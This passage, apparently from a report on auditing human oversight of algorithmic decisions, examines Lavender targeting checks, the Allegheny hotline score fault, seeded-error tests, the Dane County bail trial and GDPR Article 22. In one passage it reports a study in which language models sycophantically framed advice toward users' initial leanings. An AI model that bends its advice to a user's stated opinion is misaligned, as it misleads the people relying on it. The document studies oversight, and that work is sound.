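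The officers said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, since the militants were assumed to be men. Twenty seconds is enough for that. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whose name or pattern of phone use resembled a militant's. According to the officers, the army had examined a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was wrong about roughly one in ten. If most of the people it wrongly marked were men, the check would have missed most of Lavender's errors however long the officers took.

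The Israeli military denied the account. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine every target. A week later *The Guardian* reported on a recorded 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described a machine-learning tool that had helped find Hamas commanders during fighting in 2021, and presented it as an aid to intelligence officers. His description is hard to reconcile with the first part of the denial, but it concerns an earlier conflict and does not show how long anyone spent on a target in 2023. The military has the approval records that could settle that question.

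### A promise of human involvement

In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

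None of these statements includes a way to verify what either country does or sets a minimum for what the human must see, check or be able to stop. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target was involved in every decision he approved, so his work would meet Bessent's description. China's wording sounds stricter, but neither government has defined control. Approval logs are the obvious records to inspect, but they would also reveal how each military chooses its targets, so neither is likely to show them to the other.

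### Reading a time log

Most logs measure how long a case was open on a screen, which can be much longer than anyone spent reading it. Suppose the benefits official signs 59 of Friday's files after five seconds each and leaves the sixtieth open during an hour's lunch. Her average is 65 seconds per file, but her median is five. An auditor should therefore look at the whole distribution of times. Batches can distort a log even more. If a doctor signs a batch of fifty claims after one minute and the software records one minute for each claim, the log will show fifty minutes of review. An auditor can catch the larger errors of this kind by comparing the total recorded time with the doctor's working hours.

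Idle screens make reviews look longer than they were, so very short logged times are stronger evidence of a cursory review than long times are of a careful one. Short times can still be misleading if the official studied a paper copy, discussed the claim at a meeting, or read the file on Thursday and signed it on Friday. An auditor has to add up every session on a case, including work by colleagues, before concluding that nobody had time to review it.

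Some cases also need very little time. An official can correctly refuse a duplicate claim in five seconds. The auditor can allow for this by comparing times across cases of different difficulty. An official who takes five seconds over a duplicate and ten minutes over a contested medical report is probably reading the report, while one who takes five seconds over both is not.

Long review times prove much less than short ones. An official may spend ten minutes on a file looking for reasons to support the recommendation, or she may find a mistake and lack the authority to correct it. She may also have only a summary to read, and then she cannot learn what it left out, however long she spends. Records of which documents she opened are better evidence than review time, because a medical report she never opened cannot have influenced her.

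An agency could set a minimum review time by disabling the "approve" button for the first two minutes. Sixty files opened one at a time would then take at least two hours, which could help if the official uses the time to read. But if her manager still expects sixty letters by four o'clock, she can open several files at once and wait for the buttons to become active, and the log would record two minutes of review for every claimant whether or not she read the file.

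## The Allegheny child welfare hotline: do people catch the machine's errors?

A time log can show that an official had no time to read a file, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. To test that, an auditor has to know when the software was wrong and what it should have shown. A fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced cases where both are known.

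### The score and the flag

Teachers, relatives and others call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call worker gathers the details and recommends whether the county should investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"), and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, they have also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the software. Two statistical models used county records about the family, including its earlier child welfare cases and its criminal justice and behavioural health records. One model estimated the probability that the authorities would place the child outside the home, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The software displayed the highest score that any child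 in the call received from either model.

If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the software also flagged the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could screen the call out with a supervisor's approval.

### Scores that were wrong by accident

Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with five earlier reports could be scored as if it had none. After the county discovered the fault, researchers could compare the score workers had seen with one recalculated from the correct records. Some smaller differences between the two scores arose because the facts changed during a case, for instance when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

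The fault created a natural experiment, an unplanned event that lets researchers make a comparison they might otherwise have had to arrange. Two calls might both have shown a score of 13 when one should have shown an 18. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have screened in both kinds of call equally often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Calls that warranted the flag were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

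The workers paid some attention to the tool. After the county introduced it, they screened in 71 percent of calls whose recalculated score was high enough for the flag, up from 58 percent before. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many calls as its resources allow.

The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Workers screened in 66 percent of all flagged calls and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the hotline's data with a slightly different sample and counted only 41 mistaken flags. With so few calls, a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the difference from 66 percent could be due to chance.

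The 2022 analysis also compared mistakenly flagged calls with similar calls that had no flag. The estimated odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the flagged calls, but this result was not statistically significant at the researchers' threshold. Workers may therefore have doubted the mistaken flags a little but still followed them too often.

### What the comparison leaves open

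Most of the errors were small. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the score was off by more than five points in only 10 percent of cases, so the hotline's record contains few tests of whether people catch gross errors.

The fault also didn't affect calls at random. A false zero changes a score only if the true value isn't zero, so families with longer records were more likely to be affected. Fogliato and colleagues found that calls with too low a score were riskier than other calls with the same recalculated score. The low scores may have discouraged workers from investigating some of these calls, but the averages would hide this because the calls were riskier to begin with. The comparison shows that workers didn't follow the score blindly, but it can't rule out that the score partly influenced them.

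The recalculated score is also only what the tool would have displayed if it had worked properly, and it can be wrong about the child. A worker who screened out a call with a correct score of 19 may have been right. A better check is what happened after an investigation. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. According to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. But nobody investigated the calls that workers screened out, so these figures leave out any child they wrongly passed over.

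### What the workers knew

The false zeros corrupted the score's inputs, but workers could still open the correct records in the county's data system. They also had the details of the call, and many had learned the job before the tool existed.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues later watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors at the hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). One worker had handled a call whose high score seemed to come mainly from the father's record, but she knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller described a possibly dangerous visiting relative whom the tool had not counted. Workers also discounted scores raised by several reports when they believed separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.

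Officials need independent information like this to check the software's recommendations. If an official has only a summary that looks the same whether the software is right or wrong, they are as likely to reject a right recommendation as a wrong one. At the hotline, a mistake in the county's records would have misled the workers and skewed the tool's output, and only the call could have exposed it.

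The workers may have decided mainly from the call and the records, giving the score little weight, without realising that it was wrong. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and rarely changed a decision to fit a score. Whether or not workers noticed the errors, the decision depended on their own assessment. But those who never noticed might follow wrong scores if a heavier workload made them rely more on the score.

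Fogliato and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had screened in the same number of calls, starting with the highest scores. It would have screened in 66 percent of calls involving Black children and 51 percent of the rest. With workers deciding, the rates were 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. The gap had also been 9 points before the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse (2026), using a different method, finds that the tool reduced racial disparities compared with the earlier practice. The two studies disagree about the tool's effect, but the gap was smaller with workers deciding than it would have been with the tool alone, which is further evidence that the workers influenced the outcomes.

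### The hotline after 2017

Working conditions have changed since the fault. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the flag. Workers also had to explain each override in writing, which they found tedious. Some said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Workers thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. Only four of the nine call workers were sure they had done the job without it.

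According to its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county still uses the tool, but it has changed what workers see. By 2024, if a household scored 18 to 20 and had a child under 16, the screen showed "high-risk protocol", without a number, and the default decision was "screen in". If the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven, the screen showed "low-risk protocol" and the default was "screen out". Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do.

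In 2016 and 2017, a worker who distrusted a low score did not have to override a default. The reassuring results for scores that were too low come from that period, so they may not hold for the current system.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

An auditor does not have to wait for a fault. In a seeded error test, she places known wrong outputs in the approver's queue, with safeguards, and measures the catch rate, *c*, by counting how many the approver stops. The auditor also needs the false alarm rate, *f*, which is the share of correct outputs that the approver wrongly rejects. If a share *b* of all outputs are wrong, the override rate is

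*v* = *bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*

The simpler formula for New Haven's committee left out the second term, on the assumption that the approver never rejects a good proposal.

Suppose two benefits officials, Anna and Ben, each receive 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a claim, and 100 of them are wrong.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 80 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 18 of 900 | 81 of 900 |
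| Override rate | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 38 | 164 |

Anna corrects most of the software's errors, while Ben leaves the office with more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. A manager who looks only at override rates would think them equally careful. Their entropy-based human shares would also be the same if both spread their overrides evenly between grants and refusals.

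Ben could raise his catch rate to 80 percent by rejecting far more files, so the catch rate is not enough either. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from her readiness to reject. David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook. The theory assumes that every file gives the reviewer some impression of how likely the output is to be wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects any file whose impression exceeds a threshold. If impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

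*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. This distance is the reviewer's sensitivity. Anna's is 2.9 and Ben's is 0.4. With a sensitivity of 0.4, Ben could reach Anna's catch rate only by also rejecting about two thirds of the correct recommendations.

The same calculation roughly estimates how well the hotline's staff recognised errors, if the recalculated score is treated as correct. For displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff screened in 60 percent of the calls whose score was too low and 30 percent of the others, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.8. For the flag, they screened out 43 percent of the mistakenly flagged calls and 34 percent of all flagged calls, which corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 0.2. Both figures probably understate the workers' skill,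 because some of their departures from a correct score will have been justified.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker, applies the theory to human oversight, treating inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signals to detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adopts their approach and stresses that overseers must be able to notice the relevant cues, which poor training or inattention can prevent.

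The two weaknesses need different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information, more time or training. More training would not have helped the hotline staff who agreed with the tool against their own judgement, because they had already recognised a problem. Their threshold for overriding the tool was too high, and the county could lower it by making overrides easier to record or by no longer monitoring how often they occur.

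### False guns in real bags

Airports have run seeded error tests for decades. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, software that displayed images of guns and other threats in X-rays of passengers' bags and recorded whether security staff noticed. Schwaninger and Wales find the underlying idea in a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

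*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software inserted the fake threats into the images of 2.9 percent of bags. When a screener reported a threat, the software immediately showed whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the same bag again without it.

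To find out whether the plants measured anything useful, the researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the items in 79 percent of these tests. A screener whose catch rate for plants was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The plants helped to distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but screeners caught a larger share of the plants than of the real items. An auditor who finds that officials catch 90 percent of planted errors should therefore expect them to catch a smaller share of the software's own errors.

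The airport's software did not record false alarms separately. It counted all rejected bags together, including the many that staff reject because of liquids or laptops. A benefits office can measure false alarms by also planting recommendations that experts have already confirmed as correct.

Planted images can also show when reviewers perform badly. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. An office could similarly compare its catch rates on Monday morning and Friday afternoon.

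### How many errors to plant

How many errors to plant depends on what the auditor wants to know. If an official catches 80 percent of them, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points for 25 planted errors, 8 points for 100 and 4 points for 400. An official who signs sixty files a day, with errors planted in 2 percent of them, will see 100 planted errors in about four months of working days. Ten officials will see 100 between them in less than two weeks, which may be enough to estimate the office's catch rate but not to estimate any one official's with much precision.

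Ranking individual screeners takes more plants. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. On average over the four years, a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, required 125 plants per screener in each half-year. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, and this required 214.

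Ceremonial approval takes much less testing to detect. If an official signs all of 30 planted errors, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that the official catches fewer than 10 percent of such errors, because someone who caught 10 percent would miss 30 in a row only about 4 percent of the time. The errors should be plain to anyone who reads the file, since subtle ones would test the official's expertise instead. One suitable error is a refusal for missing medical evidence when the medical report is attached.

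### Reviewers who spot the plants

Planted cases lose their value if reviewers recognise them. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. At the airport they studied, the average catch rate rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had seen the same images too often. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year.

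Office staff might recognize a planted file by an unfamiliar reference number or a mistake that the real software never makes. Hotline workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they discussed puzzling scores across an open room, so they would probably discuss a planted error too. The auditor should choose errors that the software has really made, give different officials different errors, and use each error only once.

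She should also have experts recheck a random sample of ordinary signed files, which serves the same purpose as the airport's covert tests. If officials catch 90 percent of planted errors but miss most comparable real ones, they are probably recognising the planted ones.

Reviewers can catch an unusually high share of planted errors even if they don't recognise any of them as planted. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports use planted images partly to counter this. If the benefits software is wrong once in 200 files and the auditor plants an error in every twentieth, officials will learn to expect errors and look harder. This may help claimants during the test, but the measured catch rate will be higher than in an ordinary week. Planting errors less often reduces the problem but makes the test longer.

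### Planting errors in live cases

A false score at a child welfare hotline could leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong, whereas a false gun in an X-ray delays a passenger by a few seconds. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered a deliberate trial with false scores ethically unfeasible, which is why the accident was so useful to them.

A test is easier to justify for benefit decisions because they can usually wait a few hours. The safest test uses copies of closed claims with new names and dates, because no claimant is waiting for the result. The office would still have to block the letters and payments that follow a signature, and somebody outside the team should keep a list of the copies and confirm each evening that none has led to action. If the auditor instead changes the recommendation on a live claim, the software should tell the official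 about the change as soon as she signs and ask her to decide again with the correct recommendation.

Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are planted, and they should learn the result of each test quickly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake relied on it less, so officials who aren't told which errors were planted could come to distrust software that is usually right. The tests also take time away from real claimants. At five minutes a file, reviewing 100 planted files takes a little over eight hours.

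An agency whose decisions can't wait could give its staff old cases in a training session, although they may be more careful when they know it is an exercise. It can also store the inputs, the displayed output and the software version for every case, so that it can learn from the next accidental fault. Allegheny had kept the displayed scores, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they couldn't work out what wrong scores it would have produced for calls from before August 2016, when workers still made decisions without seeing a score.

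## Judges in Dane County: decisions with and without the algorithm

Planted errors show only whether a reviewer stops bad recommendations. To learn how she would decide ordinary cases without a recommendation, an agency can hide the software's output in randomly chosen cases, a method called randomised withholding. The bail court of Dane County, Wisconsin, did this for two and a half years.

### Odd and even case numbers

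People held in the county jail after an arrest usually appear within about two days before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who sets the terms of release. The main choice is between a signature bond, which lets the person go home on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must pay before release. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the trial, describes hearings of three to seven minutes. The commissioner reads a police officer's sworn account and hears from a prosecutor and a public defender.

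In 2017 the county added a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record to score their risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, but the commissioner may ignore the recommendation.

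From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, county staff calculated the scores in every eligible case but printed them only if the case number was even. In odd-numbered cases their software blocked the printout. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so nobody could choose which group a case went into. Everyone in the courtroom knew the case number and would have noticed a missing printout.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare the decisions with the recommendations. Their counts give these percentages:

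| | Printout hidden (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner chose a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Commissioner chose cash bail when the formula recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Commissioner chose cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The printout made no apparent difference to the share of signature bonds, but agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The printout made the commissioner harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and these changes cancelled out in the total. An auditor who compared only the number of claims granted before and after an office bought software could miss the software's influence in the same way.

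The full trial confirmed the pattern. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final report, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 percent when he did not.

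Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the commissioner had the printout. Poland's labour ministry had welcomed the same reduction in variation among its counsellors.

### Influence without better decisions

It is hard to tell whether the shift improved the decisions, because when the commissioner demands cash bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to get around this. The groups with and without the printout should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If more of those people receive one in the group with the printout, correspondingly fewer face unnecessary cash bail.

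In the first-year data, 52.4 percent of people in the hidden group and 53.1 percent in the shown group received a signature bond and had no new criminal activity. Unnecessary cash bail was thus an estimated 0.7 points lower in the shown group. The share who received a signature bond and did have new criminal activity was 22.4 percent in the hidden group and 21.3 percent in the shown group. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy.

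The researchers also estimated that following the formula alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner imposed. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and he chose it in about 25 percent. Llama 3, an open language model far weaker than those of 2026, was also harsher than he was when given the same information.

In the full trial, 28 percent of people in the shown group had new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent in the hidden group. The groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates or days in jail. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA separated high and low risks poorly in Dane County. They also estimate that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of arrested people, so even a much better score could have prevented few crimes or missed court dates.

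### Supervision after release

The printout also affected how closely some people were supervised, a decision that the two statistical papers leave out. When the commissioner referred people to the county's pretrial services office, it supervised them at a level from 0 to III, which determined how often they had to telephone or report in person. The commissioner could set the level himself, but according to Greiner and colleagues he rarely if ever did. If the case had a printout, the office automatically used the level on it. Otherwise, the staff used their own judgement.

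The same printout therefore had a modest influence on bail and almost complete influence on supervision. In most cases with a printout, no human assessed the supervision level, although a commissioner signed the order and had the authority to choose another level. An auditor who studied only the commissioner's bail decisions would have correctly concluded that he made them himself, but would have missed the printout's influence on supervision.

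The printout could also influence bail indirectly, because the lawyers had copies and the commissioner often asked them to frame their arguments around it or explain why they wanted something else. The trial measures the direct and indirect effects together, so a similar printout that only the commissioner could see might have had a smaller effect.

### What agreement leaves out

Suppose two benefits offices use the same software, and each hides the recommendation on a random 1,000 of its 2,000 claims.

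| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions matching a recommendation that officials saw | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Decisions matching a recommendation that officials did not see | 880 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Share of decisions that the recommendation changed | 2% | 40% |

Both offices agree with the software 90 percent of the time, so their override rates are 10 percent. But officials in North would have made almost all the same decisions without it, while officials in South give up their own answer in 40 percent of files.

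The auditor can measure agreement in both groups because the software calculates a recommendation even when it doesn't show it. Chance decides which claims have a hidden recommendation, so agreement that comes only from the facts of the case should be equally common in both groups. Subtracting the hidden group's agreement rate from the other group's leaves the agreement that arose because officials saw the recommendation. Poland's 99.4 percent was only the rate for officials who saw the recommendation, with no hidden group's rate to subtract.

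The subtraction gives a net figure. If *a* is the share of decisions that the recommendation moved into agreement and *r* is the share that it moved out of agreement, then

agreement when shown − agreement when hidden = *a* − *r*

The 2 and 40 percent in the table are based on the assumption that *r* is zero. Judging by the counts alone, the printout could have changed anywhere from about 5 percent to about half of the decisions in Dane County. The trial can't narrow this range, because the commissioner decided each case only once, either with the printout or without it. But a recommendation of cash bail is unlikely to have led him to choose a signature bond in many cases, so the true share is probably near the bottom of the range.

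Detecting a small effect takes many cases. With 1,000 claims in each group, the 2-point effect in North has a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the recommendation changes nothing. To reduce the margin to 1 point, she would need about 7,500 claims in each group. An official who handles sixty files a day would take 250 working days to decide the two groups together. In South, 100 claims in each group would be more than enough.

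### Advice that moved people further

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on a different task. They asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. One group worked alone, another saw AI recommendations without reasons, and a third saw recommendations with a written rationale.

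Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely than those without it to side with its recommendation, especially when they rejected an entry. If that is a relative increase, the equivalent figure for the Dane County commissioner is 8 percent. The evaluators with AI also made better decisions, whereas the commissioner's reliance on the software brought no measurable improvement.

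*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a revised version of the paper, concludes that written rationales made people rely on the AI more under the pressure of rapid screening. The 2024 version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had reported that deeper engagement with the AI's subjective reasons for rejection was associated with more agreement, particularly in the group without rationales. The effect of explanations is therefore less certain than the overall shift towards the AI's view. But an agency shouldn't assume that adding written reasons to each recommendation will make its officials more independent. The reasons could lengthen the time officials spend on a file and still make them more likely to follow the software.

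A language model and its user can also agree because the model follows the user. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people worked on tasks such as dividing an investment portfolio, forecasting the stock market or deciding whether to support a public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, then consulted a language model and made a final decision. In all 30 tasks, the model was significantly more agreeable than disagreeable, and it framed its advice sympathetically toward people's initial leaning.

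The participants were not officials deciding claims, but the same effect could occur in any office where staff consult a chatbot. If an official asks for advice and writes that a claim looks weak, the chatbot may recommend refusal because of her opinion. To find out what the model would have recommended without her influence, an auditor has to give it the file without that opinion.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

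An office can also have the official record her decision before she sees the software's recommendation, then let her change it. This provides evidence about each file, whereas withholding the recommendation gives only an average. In North, the official might first enter 880 decisions that match the hidden recommendations and 120 that do not. After seeing the recommendations, she changes 20 of the 120 to match and keeps the other 100. In South, her counterpart starts with 500 mismatches and changes 400. The auditor can then pull the files with changed decisions and ask what in the recommendation justified each change.

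Some people change their minds on a second look even without advice. To allow for this, the software can prompt for a second decision on some files without showing a recommendation, and the auditor can subtract the switches that occur there.

Having officials judge before they see the AI's advice may also protect their decisions from its errors. In two experiments on a legal task, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* compared people who judged before receiving AI support with people who judged after it. When the AI was wrong, those who judged first were closer to what the testimonies indicated. When it was right, seeing its advice first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the larger second one. Recording a judgement first complicates the measurement, however, because an official who has committed herself may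 resist advice she would normally follow. The office would then look less dependent on the software during the test than it usually is.

The main drawback is the time officials spend. If an unaided review takes five minutes, an official with sixty files a day needs five hours to review them all, and the software saves no time on them. Requiring a first judgement on only a random tenth of the files reduces this to half an hour per official per day.

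Officials may also stop taking the first judgement seriously. A busy official who knows that the recommendation is one click away could enter "grant" on every file, then change her answers after seeing it. An auditor who saw these frequent switches in the log would overestimate how far the software had changed her considered views. Her carelessness would be a sign of dependence, but the auditor could no longer tell from the log what she would have decided alone.

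Combining the two methods discourages careless first judgements. On a few randomly chosen files, the official never sees a recommendation, and her first judgement becomes the decision. She doesn't know in advance which files these are, so any first judgement might decide a real claim. Carelessness could still harm claimants, so an expert should recheck those files before the letters go out. The auditor can also compare the time she spends on first judgements with the time she spends on files where she knows no advice will come.

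### The cost of withholding a useful tool

An agency that believes in its software may see withholding it as unfair to the people whose cases go without it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how high stakes make careful evaluation essential but also harder to carry out. In Dane County, a commissioner, not the untested software, decided bail in every case. For people in the hidden group, the commissioner decided without a score, as the county had done for everyone until 2017.

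Confidence in a tool is also poor evidence that withholding it does harm. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who held the vast majority of the hearings, called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. When Greiner asked him in December 2019 what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail, he replied, "I'd be astonished." The county ended randomization before the final report. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that staff would print the PSA for every eligible person in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report, four years later, found no effect on any of these outcomes.

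The people who were worse off may actually have been those with even case numbers. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, those with even numbers had to post cash bail more often than similar people with odd numbers, and the public was no safer as a result.

The objection is much stronger if earlier trials have shown that a tool prevents serious harm. An office could then hide the recommendation in a tenth of cases instead of half. This would affect a fifth as many people and make the margin of error about two thirds wider. The office could also exempt urgent cases, but the trial would then not measure how officials handle them.

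### One commissioner

Hanson heard most of the cases, so the trial mainly measures how one man used the PSA. More of his hearings would make the estimate for him more precise, but another commissioner might follow every recommendation or never look at the printout. Hanson paid more attention to the score for missed court dates than to the recommendation, and little to the violence flag, so the 5.6-point rise in agreement may understate how much the whole printout affected him.

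One commissioner is far too few to show whether scores of this kind change bail decisions across the United States, but he is the right person to study for an auditor asking who had decision authority in this courtroom. An office of ten officials would be harder to audit, because an average shift of 5 points could mean that all ten rely slightly on the software or that one of them follows it in half of his files. The auditor should therefore estimate the effect for each official, or at least compare new staff with experienced staff and quiet days with busy ones.

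### Influence that remains when the tool is hidden

Hanson told the researchers that he got better at guessing the hidden scores as he became familiar with the PSA. If he used those guesses, the PSA also influenced his decisions in the cases where the scores were hidden, and comparing the two groups understates its influence. Imai and colleagues found no evidence that seeing the printout in one case affected later ones, but their test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. They also analyzed only each person's first arrest in the study, which keeps Hanson's memory of someone's earlier printout from affecting the result but doesn't remove the effect of what he had learned about how the formula works.

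Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change as they use the tool. They define a "skilling effect" by comparing people who lose the tool after using it with people who never had it. The effect can be good or bad, since users may learn from the tool or forget how to manage without it.

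They define the effect for the outcomes of the people being decided about, but the same comparison works for agreement with the software. Suppose that before an office introduces its software, officials would match the recommendations on 50 percent of files. After a year of use, they match 90 percent of the recommendations they see and 80 percent of those they do not. Hiding the recommendations in some cases would then give an influence of 90 − 80 = 10 points, even though agreement has risen by 40 points, from 50 to 90 percent. If nothing else has changed, the other 30 points come from what officials have learned from the software and now apply without it.

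Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the two by randomising officials instead of cases. Some officials always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Dane County could hardly have done this, because one commissioner heard most of the cases. The design also requires an agency to keep some staff away from the software for the whole trial, and colleagues who use it may still influence them.

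A cheaper option is to run the software for a few months before launch and store its recommendations without showing them to anyone. This records how often officials agree with the software before it can influence them. An agency that didn't do this can run the software on old files, but it has to rule out other reasons for any change in agreement. Around the time Dane County introduced the PSA, it also sped up first hearings, stopped requiring drug tests for every defendant and began sending text reminders of court dates. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2017 would mix the effects of these reforms with whatever Hanson learned from the scores.

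## SCHUFA, Uber and the legal tests of human involvement

The Dane County trial measured how much a printout changed a commissioner's bail decisions. Courts seldom have such evidence when they decide whether a person was involved enough in a decision to satisfy the law. They usually rely on internal rules and on what an institution can explain about its own staff, so a case can depend on who must provide that explanation.

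### Article 22 and the token signature

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

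Regulators discount token human involvement when judging whether a decision is "solely" automated under Article 22. Otherwise, a bank could strip applicants of the article's protection by paying a clerk to approve every automated decision, without changing any outcomes. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes British guidance under which a decision that someone "rubber-stamped" can still count as solely automated. Reviewers had to check the system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

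An institution that relies on human review must show that its reviewers can affect the result. Two European rulings from 2023 dealt with this at different stages of the decision process. One concerned a score that SCHUFA supplied to lenders, and the other concerned Uber employees who approved what software had flagged.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

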